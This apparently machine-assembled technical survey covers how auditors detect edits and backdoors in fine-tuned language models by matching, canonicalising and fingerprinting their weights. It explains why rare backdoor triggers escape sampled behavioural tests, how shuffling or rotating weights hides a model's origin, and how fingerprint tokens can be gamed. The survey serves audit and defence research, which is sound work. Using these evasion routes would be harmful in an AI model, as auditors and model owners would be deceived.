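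Low-rank fine-tuning can leave a distinctive mark on the weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the singular directions of weight matrices before and after training. After LoRA training, some of the ten strongest directions resembled none of the original ones. These are called intruder dimensions, and none appeared after full fine-tuning. This makes sense because an adapter concentrates its change in a few directions, while full fine-tuning can spread a change of the same norm over thousands. One adapter of rank 2,048 also had no intruder dimensions. An auditor can therefore take intruder dimensions as a hint about how the model was trained, but not as a sign of harmful behaviour, since ordinary LoRA training also produces them.

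### Predicting what a fine-tune forgets

If weight distance predicts behaviour poorly, a distance between outputs should predict it better. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on forgetting, the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it many times on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. For each measure, the table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic fit explains.

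| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from base to fine-tune, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL from fine-tune to base, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot. In language models, the first measure had an R² of 0.71.

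*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which would give an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. It estimated the KL from only 100 examples, so noise may have lowered the correlation. KL seems to predict forgetting better than weight distance does, but not well enough to replace testing the old abilities directly.

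### What the chosen prompts leave out

A KL figure is an average over a set of prompts and can be very different on others, so it means little unless the auditor states which prompts it covers. In Tcheng and Zhu's experiment, the robot model with 256 numbers from the evolutionary search succeeded 92% of the time on the two training tasks. On the eight other tasks, its success rate was 24%, down from 96%.

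Benchmark scores have the same problem, and they can also hide changes that cancel out. If fine-tuning corrects 50 answers and makes 50 others wrong, the score stays the same. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment when they ran StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, on their misaligned models, because the training had mainly changed the answers to harmless questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise found that the misalignment was broad but uneven across questions. Measured misalignment can also shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026).

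Backdoors are the extreme case. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in a million and produces a KL of 10 when it does. The trigger adds 0.00001 to the average KL, about 90 times less than the median KL from rounding weights to 8 bits. The auditor would probably not sample it, since 1,000 random prompts have a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. If all 1,000 show no bad behaviour, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that bad behaviour occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of such prompts, and an attacker can choose a trigger far rarer than that.

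A large weight change can even have no effect at all on a whole set of prompts. *Zero-Direction Probing* (2025) proves, under an assumption about the Fisher matrix, that changes confined to input directions the base's activations never use leave the KL at zero to second order. For a change to a single matrix, a stronger result follows directly. Suppose ΔW = σuvᵀ and v is at right angles to every activation vector a that reaches this matrix on the auditor's prompts. Then

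ΔW·a = σu(vᵀa) = 0,

however large σ is. The two models agree exactly on all those prompts. A trigger that produces an activation along v would still switch the change on. But σ, u and v remain visible in the weight difference, and weight-based backdoor detection relies on this.

### A "small modification" in European law

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, and a company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become a provider itself. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute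 (the amount of calculation) used to train the original model.

According to the law firm Freshfields, if the company can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The rule applies only to downstream companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, and that a downstream company's duties cover only its modification. In April 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third threshold and said that companies would cross it only in exceptional circumstances. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, in *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*, that companies making only "a small modification" should not face undue burdens.

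Compute has practical advantages as a legal measure. A company can estimate it before training begins, and reordering or rotating the finished weights doesn't change it. It also roughly tracks the scale of a project, and adding broad new capabilities often takes a large project. But it doesn't measure how far or in which direction the weights moved, or how the model's behaviour changed.

Training a 14-billion-parameter model for one pass through the 6,000 answers of risky financial advice, at most 2,048 tokens each, takes about 10¹⁸ operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. That is about 1/30,000 of the lower of the two fallback thresholds. Someone who plants a backdoor by editing the weights directly may use no training compute.

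## Matching a suspect's weights to its base

If someone has reordered, rescaled or rotated the suspect's weights, the auditor has to undo that before subtracting the base weights. Matching does this by searching for the equivalent version of the suspect's weights that is closest to the base.

The auditor uses only exact symmetries, so matching changes the suspect's weights but not the function it computes. If that function differs from the base's, at least one weight must still differ after matching. A bad match can't erase all evidence of an edit that changes the function, but it can make the edit harder to find by leaving weight differences that have no effect on the function.

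### An example with three hidden units

This example adds a third unit to the two-unit ReLU network from earlier. Unit A has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 1, unit B has (3, −1) and −1, and unit C has (1, 1) and 1. Suppose fine-tuning raised C's second incoming weight from 1 to 1.5. Someone then multiplied B's incoming weights by 10, divided its outgoing weight by 10, and stored the units in the order B, C, A. If the auditor subtracts the base from this file without first undoing the rescaling and reordering, the norm of the difference is 708% of the base's norm.

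The auditor first computes the cosine similarity between each suspect unit's incoming weights and those of each base unit. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, so the rescaling of B does not affect it.

| Suspect's unit | Incoming | Outgoing | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | Cosine with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (30, −10) | −0.1 | 0.141 | 1.000 | 0.447 |
| Row 2 | (1, 1.5) | 1 | 0.992 | 0.263 | 0.981 |
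| Row 3 | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.949 |

Rows 2 and 3 both resemble A most closely, so choosing the best partner for each row separately would use A twice and leave C without a partner. The linear assignment problem is to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing row 1 with B, row 2 with C and row 3 with A gives 1 + 0.981 + 1 = 2.981. The next best of the six possible pairings, which swaps the partners of rows 2 and 3, gives 2.941. For large layers, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every possible one.

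The auditor then puts the suspect's units in the order A, B, C, moving each outgoing weight along with its incoming ones. The difference is still 637% of the norm because B is still rescaled. B's incoming weights are 10 times as large as in the base and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large, so rescaling by a factor of 10 explains both changes. After the auditor undoes this rescaling, the only remaining difference is the 0.5 that fine-tuning added to C, which is 11% of the norm.

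Choosing the scale factor that minimizes the distance to the base can count part of a real edit as rescaling. C's incoming weights are 1.27 times as long as in the base, but its outgoing weight hasn't shrunk, so rescaling alone can't explain the change. Minimizing the distance would still rescale C by about 1.18, reducing the measured difference from 0.5 to 0.36.

In a gated MLP, gate rows are the safest way to pair units, since nobody can rescale a gate row or flip its sign without changing the function. Once the auditor has paired the units, the ratio of the up rows' lengths gives the size of any rescaling factor, and a cosine near −1 between the up rows means that someone flipped the sign. The down column should have changed by the inverse factor. Pairing the units in one layer of Mistral-7B-v0.3 takes about 206 million cosines, which an ordinary graphics processor can compute quickly.

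### Attention heads and the residual stream

Attention heads can also change places, and each head can have its own basis. Theus and colleagues match heads by their products W_KᵀW_Q and W_OW_V, which don't depend on the basis. For every pair of heads, one from each model, they add up the squared differences between the products, then solve an assignment problem to choose the matches. With grouped-query attention, the auditor would match the groups first and then the query heads inside each group.

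The auditor can then estimate a matched head's value-output basis by least squares. If W_V belongs to the base and W_V′ to the suspect, the task is to find the S that minimises ‖SW_V − W_V′‖², and the solution is

S = W_V′W_Vᵀ(W_VW_Vᵀ)⁻¹.

Replacing W_V′ by S⁻¹W_V′ and W_O′ by W_O′S brings the head back into the base's basis. For a head of size 128 in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, fitting S means estimating 16,384 unknowns from 524,288 numbers. For two unrelated random matrices, the best S would reach a cosine similarity of only about 0.18, so a close fit is strong evidence. The fit doesn't use the output matrix, which therefore provides a separate check. For queries and keys under RoPE, S has two free numbers per rotary pair, and the auditor can fit each pair separately.

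For the residual stream, the unknown matrix O must be orthogonal. Finding the orthogonal O that minimises ‖OX − Y‖², where X holds weights from the base and Y the corresponding weights from the suspect, is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since O preserves lengths,

‖OX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2⟨OX, Y⟩,

where ⟨OX, Y⟩ is the sum of entry-by-entry products. Only this last term depends on O. Writing the singular value decomposition of YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ turns it into

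⟨OX, Y⟩ = Σᵢ σᵢ (VᵀOᵀU)ᵢᵢ.

The matrix VᵀOᵀU is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when the matrix is the identity, which gives O = UVᵀ.

A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has over 8 million free parameters, enough to make unrelated weights appear to match. When Zhu and colleagues tried to undo rotations by least squares on single weight matrices, the rotations they found also aligned independently trained models, so they judged the approach unreliable. For two unrelated square matrices with random entries, the best rotation raises the cosine similarity from 0 to about 0.75.

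Chance similarity falls when the same rotation has to fit more numbers. The embedding matrix of Mistral-7B-v0.3 has a vector for each of 32,768 tokens, and its chance similarity is only about 0.3. The tokeniser also fixes the order of the embeddings, so the auditor already knows which vectors correspond. The auditor can estimate O from the embeddings and then test it on the attention and MLP matrices, which the fit didn't use.

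For a complete transformer with RMSNorm, the auditor can therefore proceed in this order:

1. Check that the two tokenisers match, and fold the normalisation gains into the neighbouring matrices of both models.
2. Estimate the residual rotation from the embeddings and undo it throughout the suspect.
3. Match the attention heads by their products, then estimate each head's bases.
4. Match each MLP's hidden units, then estimate their scales.
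5. Check that the rewritten suspect still gives the original suspect's logits, up to rounding, and only then subtract the base.

The rotation comes first because the cosine between two gate rows means little while the models use different axes for the residual stream. If the embeddings already agree without rotation, the auditor can skip step 2. In that case, the auditor can also leave the gains where they are unless someone has rescaled them.

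### From merging networks to auditing fine-tunes

Researchers developed most of these methods to merge networks trained separately on the same task. Averaging the weights of two such networks usually gives a poor model, because their units are in unrelated orders. Git Re-Basin (Ainsworth et al., 2022) reorders one network's units so that its weights match the other's as closely as possible before averaging. This worked for simple MLPs and, under some conditions, for image networks such as ResNets.

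Theus and colleagues note that reordering alone often left a barrier between transformers, meaning the loss rose partway along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. Adding head matching and a residual rotation gave the first low- or zero-barrier lines between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models. They also tried training the transformations to lower the merged model's loss. Some of their versions use soft permutations, which blend several units into one. Blending can improve a merged model, but it slightly changes the function, which makes it unsuitable for auditing.

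Matching a fine-tune to its own base is much easier than matching two independently trained networks, because every unit has a true partner that still looks almost the same. The largest average change that Wang measured in instruct models was 15.6% of the norm. A row that moves by that much at right angles to itself still has a cosine of 0.988 with its old version. Unrelated random rows with 4,096 entries typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.016, and the largest among the 206 million pairs in a Mistral layer would be about 0.09. Real rows are less random, but the gap is wide enough that a few unusual rows don't matter. Independently trained networks have no true pairing, so a matching algorithm has to choose among many weak resemblances.

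Most public fine-tunes keep their base model's ordering of units, so the correct matching moves nothing. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the raw weights of models from seven families without reordering them. The cosine similarity averaged 0.906 for 84 related pairs and 0.034 for 588 unrelated ones. No unrelated pair reached 0.5, but about 8% of the related pairs fell below it. An auditor can therefore compare the raw weights first and try matching if the similarity is unexpectedly low.

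### Testing whether two models are related

An auditor should know that a base is the right one before subtracting it. Zhu and colleagues turned matching into a statistical test of whether two models started from independent random weights. Each of their tests gives a p-value, the probability of seeing at least the observed similarity if the models are independent.

The p-values are exact if every ordering of a trained model's hidden units is equally likely, which is true when training is equivariant and the starting weights are random. If the other model is independent, it should be no more similar, on average, to the actual ordering than to shuffled versions. One version of the test shuffles a model 99 times and ranks the distance between the two models' original weights among all 100 distances, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

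A faster version matches the rows of the two models' up matrices by cosine similarity and asks how close the resulting pairing π is to leaving each row in place. For h hidden units, it computes the Spearman rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)),

which is 1 if every row pairs with the row of the same number. For independent models, π is equally likely to be any of the h! orderings, so the distribution of r is known and gives a p-value without any shuffling. Each layer gives a separate p-value, and Fisher's method combines them into one. Another version does the same with the hidden activations instead of the up matrices.

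Zhu and colleagues applied all three versions to 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. The tests identified all 69 dependent pairs. For these pairs, the shuffling version gave p-values of about 0.01, the lowest it can give, and the two matching versions gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for ordinary 64-bit arithmetic. For the 141 independent pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models. On larger models, the up-matrix test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, came from Llama 2 70B.

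Comparing outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama is a fine-tune of Llama 2, but by one measure its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than the independently trained Amber's did.

The proof relies on assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained, so an auditor who trusts the base can avoid a false alarm without trusting the supplier. But a supplier can hide the relationship by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. When Zhu and colleagues shuffled, rotated and rescaled Llama 2 7B and compared it with the original, the matching versions of the test gave p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, which are no evidence of a connection.

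They therefore designed another test for models that someone may have rewritten. They run the same text through both models and record the gate and up activations in each MLP. They match the hidden units once by gate activations and again by up activations, then measure how well the two pairings agree. Any shuffle has to move a unit's gate and up rows together, so the pairings agree for related models however the units are ordered. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these activations. For unrelated models, the pairings should agree only by chance.

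This test gave values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ for all the dependent pairs and for the rewritten copy of Llama 2. Its values for the 141 independent pairs were roughly evenly spread, so they behave like p-values in practice, although no theorem guarantees this. Zhu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data from different random starts. At four points in training, the test gave values from 0.027 to 0.81, so using the same data and method didn't make the models look related.

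The test also withstood a harsher attack, in which Zhu and colleagues replaced the 32 MLPs of Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time. Each replacement was twice as wide, randomly initialised, and trained to imitate the original's outputs. The statistic for the replaced layer was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ in 31 cases. In the other, where the replacement imitated the original much less accurately, it was still about 10⁻²⁶. The new units had evidently become similar to the old ones, so a tiny value doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights directly.

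GPT-2 has no gate rows, so the researchers first trained a gated MLP to imitate each model's original MLP. The test then gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes. None of the tests can distinguish a base and its fine-tune from two fine-tunes of the same base. A positive result therefore justifies looking for a match, but doesn't show which model came first.

### Restoring the order after other changes

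Someone who shuffles a model's neurons may also compress the model or train it further. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) tested how well matching works after such changes. They wanted to recover watermarks, which are signatures that owners hide in a model's weights and that shuffling makes unreadable. They shuffled the penultimate layer in nine vision architectures, altered the weights, and measured how many neurons they could return to their original positions.

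Their method matches each original neuron to the altered neuron with the highest cosine similarity, without requiring a one-to-one pairing. They first tried sorting the neurons by size, which needs no reference model, but the sizes were so close together that tiny changes scrambled the order. The table shows the share of neurons that cosine matching restored in three of the architectures.

| Change to the weights | ViT-B/32 | ResNet50 | YOLOv5n |
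|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for 10% of the original training epochs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 100% | 32% | 56% |
| Setting the smallest 91% of the layer's weights to zero | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Setting the smallest 99% of the layer's weights to zero | 95% | 81% | 26% |

Fine-tuning left every neuron recoverable in all nine architectures. Rounding the weights usually made the model useless before it caused matching errors. At 4 bits, for example, ResNet50 misclassified 99.9% of its test images, yet every neuron was still matched correctly. Pruning, however, can make a suspect hard to match while it still works reasonably well. With 99% of the layer's weights at zero, 19% of ResNet50's neurons were matched incorrectly, but its error had risen only from 24% to 33% because its skip connections carry information past the layer.

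De Sousa Trias and colleagues also point out a gap in their method. If someone multiplies a neuron's weights by a positive factor without compensating in the next layer, the cosine between the new and original weights stays at 1, but the network's function changes. In their demonstration, a network altered this way no longer detected the pedestrians in a street scene. They recommend also comparing the lengths of the weight vectors. The auditor in the three-unit example did this by comparing incoming and outgoing lengths before accepting a scale.

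### Where matching fails

Duplicate units have no unique matching, because only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. The auditor should therefore add up those weights in each model and compare the totals.

Similar activations are a weaker sign of duplication than similar weights. De Sousa Trias and colleagues found two neurons in an image classifier whose outputs on a test image had a cosine similarity of 1, although their weights had a similarity of −0.02. An auditor who matched these neurons by their activations on a few inputs could easily confuse them, but could tell them apart by their weights.

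Long retraining gradually removes the advantage of a common origin. Tang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with six models that other developers had trained further, and raw weight similarity had clearly dropped for some of them. As the cosines of true pairs fall towards those of wrong pairs, the assignment starts to make mistakes. Even a perfect assignment then leaves a large ΔW, in which a small malicious edit is hard to find.

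Matching is harder when pruning has made the suspect narrower than its base. If pruning removed only hidden units, an assignment algorithm can leave the extra base units without partners. But when Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-3B, it also reduced the residual stream from 4,096 coordinates to 3,072, so the two models' rows have different lengths and the cosine similarity between them is undefined. The activation test of Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares the units' activations on the same text. It found a counterpart in the 8B model for all 28 layers of the 3B model, but for only 13 of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2-1B, which Meta pruned more heavily. In the 3B model's first MLP, the 8,192 surviving units were spread across the original 14,336. An auditor who paired them in order with the first 8,192 base units would have mismatched nearly all of them.

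Matching can also fail because the best residual rotation and the best pairing of the hidden units depend on each other. Theus and colleagues note that the joint problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They improve one transformation at a time while holding the others fixed, which can stop at a solution that isn't the best. An auditor can usually avoid this problem by using the fine-tune's embeddings to find the rotation first, unless the supplier retrained the embeddings or replaced the vocabulary.

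An assignment algorithm always returns a complete pairing, even for units that have no true partner. Suppose an attacker overwrote one hidden unit with backdoor weights. The algorithm would pair it with the leftover base unit, with a cosine similarity near 0, but the average similarity over 14,336 units would barely change. The auditor should list the least similar pairs instead of relying on the average.

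### Shuffling weights to destroy hidden programs

Defenders can use the same symmetry against malware hidden in a model's weights. The malware is an ordinary computer program, stored as small changes to many weights and unrelated to the model's behavior. Separate code collects the program from known positions in the file and runs it. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) shuffles hidden units and attention heads before anyone uses the model. This leaves the model's outputs unchanged but moves the pieces of the program, so they are no longer where the code looks for them.

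The simplest methods hide the payload in the last bits of each weight, where almost any change to the weights destroys it. The MaleficNet attack adds error correction, which lets the payload survive added noise, fine-tuning and pruning. Gilkarov and Dubin used MaleficNet to hide nine real malware samples in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the payload's signal-to-noise ratio. An attacker can't recover the payload when this ratio is below 1. The shuffle lowered the ratio from between 6.9 and 7.8 to between −2.1 and −0.9, while adding a little random noise to the weights left it unchanged.

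The model's score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, was 18.09 before the shuffle and 18.01 after it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Four image classifiers lost at most 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. But in the image classifiers, shuffling less than about 40% of the parameters didn't reliably stop the attack. The full version of the shuffle moves about 60% of Llama-3.2-1B's parameters, so an attacker could hide a small enough payload in the rest.

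The security proof in *NeuPerm* also assumes that the attacker reads the payload from its original positions. An attacker who includes enough information about the original units could match them and restore the order, much as De Sousa Trias and colleagues did for watermarks. A company may have good reasons to shuffle every model it downloads, but any suspect model it later gives auditors will no longer line up with its base.

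### Removing a backdoor by way of a shuffled copy

*Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, a method that uses a shuffle to remove backdoors from models. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need a small set of clean data, which was 5% of the training set in the main experiments.

The defender first copies the backdoored model and reorders the copy's units to make its internal activations as different as possible from the original's. This is matching in reverse, and the copy still computes the same function. The defender then joins the two sets of weights, θ and θ′, by a curve

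(1 − t)²θ + 2t(1 − t)θ_m + t²θ′,

where t runs from 0 to 1, and trains only the middle point θ_m on the clean data. Training keeps the models along the curve reasonably good at the ordinary task, but nothing in the clean data preserves the backdoor. A model partway along the curve, at t = 0.4, responds much less to the trigger.

That model is also worse at its ordinary task, so in a second stage the defender matches it back to the backdoored model, trains another curve between the two, and again takes the point at t = 0.4. The defender runs both stages three times to get the final model.

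Peng and colleagues tested the method on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100 image datasets, with a range of attacks and amounts of poisoned data. They counted a defence as successful if fewer than 15% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. Their method succeeded in all 32 main comparisons, while SAU, the best of the seven other defences, failed in three. Peng's method also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 4.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9.0 on ImageNet100.

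An older defence that skips the shuffle shows why it matters. It trains a similar curve from the backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned version of it, and these endpoints are so alike that the backdoor survives all the way along the curve. On CIFAR-10, one attack that blends a faint pattern into the image still worked on 99.0% of triggered images after the older defence, compared with 10.5% after Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity.

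The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Peng and colleagues prove that reordering the copy raises an upper bound on the loss along the curve, which allows a higher loss on triggered images but doesn't guarantee one. Their experiments also cover only image classifiers and image encoders, so it's uncertain whether the method would remove a backdoor from a language model, or how much it would harm the model's other abilities.

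## Canonical forms and invariants

Matching requires a trusted base model. An auditor may instead want to know which of thousands of public models a suspect came from, or may have only a summary of the base's weights. In both cases, the auditor has to remove the symmetries from each model separately. One way is to rewrite every model by the same fixed rules, so that all equivalent versions of a model end up with the same weights, called its canonical form. The other is to compute only invariants, which are quantities that are the same for every equivalent version.

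Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, require a canonical form to map equivalent objects to the same result, which must be one of those objects. A canonical form of a model is therefore a working model that computes the original function. An invariant only has to give equivalent objects the same result, so it can be a single number.

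### Choosing one version of each model

Two rules are enough for the two-unit ReLU network. The first scales each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same length, and the second stores the longer unit first. Unit A has incoming weights (1, 2) and outgoing weight 1, so both lengths become 1.50. For unit B, with (3, −1) and −1, they become 1.78. B therefore goes first, and the canonical list is

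(1.69, −0.56, 0.67, 1.34, −1.78, 1.50).

Swapping the units doesn't change the list, and neither does multiplying A's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10.

An attention head needs a rule for its basis as well. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) takes the singular value decomposition of the value-output product, W_OW_V = UΣVᵀ, and sets

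W_O = UΣ^(1/2) and W_V = Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ.

Each value coordinate then reads one input direction and writes along one output direction, with the strongest pair first. Weight decay already pushes training partway towards a particular representative, as *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) remarks about queries and keys. For a given value-output product, the sum of squared weights is at least twice the sum of the singular values. The canonical pair reaches this minimum, but so does any version of it with a rotated basis. Weight decay therefore favours balanced matrices but no particular rotation.

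Rules of this kind can cover a whole transformer with RMSNorm, RoPE and gated MLPs:

1. Fold the normalisation gains into the matrices that follow them.
2. Write the embedding matrix, with one row per token, as UΣVᵀ. Rotate the residual stream by Vᵀ, which turns the embeddings into UΣ, and flip each axis so that its largest embedding entry is positive.
3. For each group of query heads that share a value head, stack their output matrices into one tall matrix. Put this matrix and W_V into the singular basis of their product, and fix the signs in the same way.
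4. For each rotary pair, scale the query and key rows to equal total size. Then rotate both so that the first column of the pair's two key rows has a positive top entry and a zero below it.
5. For each hidden unit, scale the up row and down column to equal length, and flip both if the up row's largest entry is negative.
6. Sort the groups, and the query heads within each group, by the norms of their value-output products. Sort the hidden units by the lengths of their gate rows.

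Step 2 works because rotating the stream by O replaces V with OV, and the embeddings in the new singular basis are still UΣ. If there are no ties, two files that differ only by the symmetries in these steps end up with the same weights, apart from rounding.

### Why canonical forms jump

Exact ties are rare in a large model, but near-ties are common. Suppose two gate rows are at right angles, with lengths 1.00 and 1.01, and the canonical form puts the shorter one first. If a small update lengthens the first row to 1.02, the two units swap places. The update changes the weights by 0.02, but the canonical forms before and after it differ by 2.02, about 100 times as much.

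An MLP in Mistral-7B-v0.3 has 14,336 gate rows to sort. If their lengths span a range half the average length, neighbours in the sorted order differ by about 0.0035% on average. A fine-tune that changed one row's length by 0.1% would move that row past about 30 others. De Sousa Trias and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to restore shuffled neurons by sorting them.

The singular basis has the same weakness. Take a matrix M with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.00), and a matrix M′ with rows (1.005, 0.005) and (0.005, 1.005). They differ by 0.7% of M's norm, and both have singular values 1.01 and 1.00. But M's singular directions lie along the axes and those of M′ lie along the diagonals, so the canonical output matrices UΣ^(1/2) differ by 77% of their norm, even with the best choice of signs. The smaller the gap between two singular values, the smaller the change to the matrix that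 can rotate their singular directions. If the gap is zero, the basis can rotate freely without changing the product.

Better rules can't remove these jumps. If two hidden units have two incoming weights each, then each unit is a point in the plane, and the two points can move continuously until they have swapped places, without ever meeting. If the canonical form never jumped during this movement, the unit it stored first would stay first throughout. But the final network is the initial one with its units swapped, so it must have the same canonical form, which now puts the other unit first. The form must therefore jump somewhere along the way. Sorting plain numbers, unlike sorting rows of weights, is continuous because points on a line can't swap places without meeting.

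Dym and colleagues prove that this problem always arises when reordering vectors with two or more entries, and when rotating a set of vectors that has more vectors than dimensions. The rotation result covers the residual stream of Mistral-7B-v0.3, which has 32,768 token embeddings in 4,096 dimensions. Dym and colleagues also give an example of a natural rule that fails, which rotates a list of complex numbers until the first one is real and positive. This rule is almost the same as step 4, and it breaks down when the first number is close to zero.

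As a remedy, they average over several representatives, using averaging weights that fall to zero as a choice becomes ambiguous. For reordering distinct vectors, this takes about as many orderings as there are entries in the matrix, instead of all n!. That is still about 59 million orderings for one gate matrix in Mistral. Averaging also works better for programs that compute something from the model weights than for an auditor who wants to subtract one model from another. An auditor who has both models does better to match them directly, because matching compares each unit with its counterpart and doesn't depend on the unit's place in a sorted list.

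### Quantities that no rewriting changes

The query-key product M = W_KᵀW_Q is the simplest invariant of an attention head, since a change of the head's basis cancels inside it. A rotation O of the residual stream does change M, but it leaves the singular values alone. To prove this for both rewritings at once, suppose the gains are already folded in, and replace W_Q by SW_QOᵀ and W_K by S⁻ᵀW_KOᵀ. The new product is

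(S⁻ᵀW_KOᵀ)ᵀ(SW_QOᵀ) = OW_KᵀS⁻¹SW_QOᵀ = OMOᵀ.

If M = UΣVᵀ, then

OMOᵀ = (OU)Σ(OV)ᵀ.

The columns of OU are still orthonormal, because (OU)ᵀ(OU) = UᵀU = I, and the same holds for OV. The right-hand side is therefore a singular value decomposition of the new product, so the singular values are still the diagonal entries of Σ.

The eigenvalues stay the same too. If Mx = λx, then (OMOᵀ)(Ox) = λ(Ox), so the rotated product has the same eigenvalue with a rotated eigenvector. The same arguments apply to W_OW_V and to longer compositions. For example, multiplying a head's query-key product by the value-output product of a head in an earlier layer gives a matrix that measures how strongly the earlier head's output affects the later head's queries and keys. Rotating the stream turns this matrix into O(…)Oᵀ as well, so its spectrum (its singular values or eigenvalues) is also invariant.

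In a gated MLP, the length of each gate row is invariant, and so is the length of each up row times the length of its down column. Because these are single numbers, an auditor can sort them without small weight changes making the sorted list jump. Singular values are just as stable, since by Weyl's inequality, adding a matrix E to a matrix M moves each singular value of M by at most the largest singular value of E. Eigenvalues can move much further if M's eigenvectors are far from perpendicular.

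### What a spectrum leaves out

The matrices M and M′ above have the same singular values but represent different functions. A more extreme case is a change σuvᵀ that makes a model refuse a request whenever the input has a component along v. Replacing u with a direction that makes the model comply doesn't change the singular values.

This happens because singular values stay the same under more transformations than the model's symmetries. A residual rotation turns the input and output directions of M together, giving OMOᵀ. Rotating them independently, giving O₁MO₂ᵀ, also preserves the singular values but generally changes the function. For a head of size 128 in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, specifying the product takes 1,032,192 numbers, but it has only 128 nonzero singular values.

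If two value-output products have different spectra, no combination of basis changes and residual rotations can turn one into the other, but matching spectra prove very little about the functions.

### From weight directions to invariant fingerprints

Most tests of invariants on real models come from research on fingerprints, which are short summaries that let developers recognise copies and fine-tunes of their models. Much of this research builds on *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which observed that the direction of a model's weight vector barely changes during further training once pretraining has converged. That makes the cosine similarity between two models' weights a simple fingerprint, but reordering defeats it. When Tang and colleagues reordered the hidden units, attention coordinates and residual axes of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each model's cosine similarity with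 its original fell to 0.09 and 0.04 respectively.

*HuRef* therefore adds three invariant terms per layer, which stayed at 1.0000 in the same test. They combine weight products with the embeddings of selected tokens. If the rows of E are those embeddings, a term built from the query-key product has the form EMEᵀ. A rotation of the stream cancels:

(EOᵀ)(OMOᵀ)(OEᵀ) = EMEᵀ.

The tokens act as landmarks, so these terms keep much of the directional information that a spectrum discards. They are also large, taking up 384 MiB for 4,096 tokens and two layers.

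Tang and colleagues tested the invariant terms on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, and identified 93.9% of the related pairs with no false positives. However, long retraining made related models harder to identify. The similarity between Llama 2 7B and CodeLlama was only 0.02 by the invariant terms, compared with 0.53 by the plain cosine.

A dishonest accuser can also cheat by choosing tokens that make unrelated models look alike. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) used a genetic algorithm to find such tokens for Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B. After 100 generations, the search had raised the similarity of the models' fingerprints from 28% to 95% without changing either model. An auditor should therefore fix the set of tokens before seeing the models.

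### Spectra of the query-key product

*SELF* uses no inputs. For each of the first eight layers, it computes the query-key product summed over all heads, copying shared keys where a model uses grouped-query attention. It keeps the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues by magnitude, and scales each list to length 1. This gives a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers, and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their fingerprints.

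This fingerprint is unaffected by changes of basis inside heads and by reordering the heads or the axes of the residual stream. It sums over heads and rescales the lists, so it is also unaffected by file conversions that reorder rotary coordinates or divide all queries by a constant. The published method uses the query and key matrices as stored, so an auditor has to fold the gains into them first to make the fingerprint invariant to general residual rotations.

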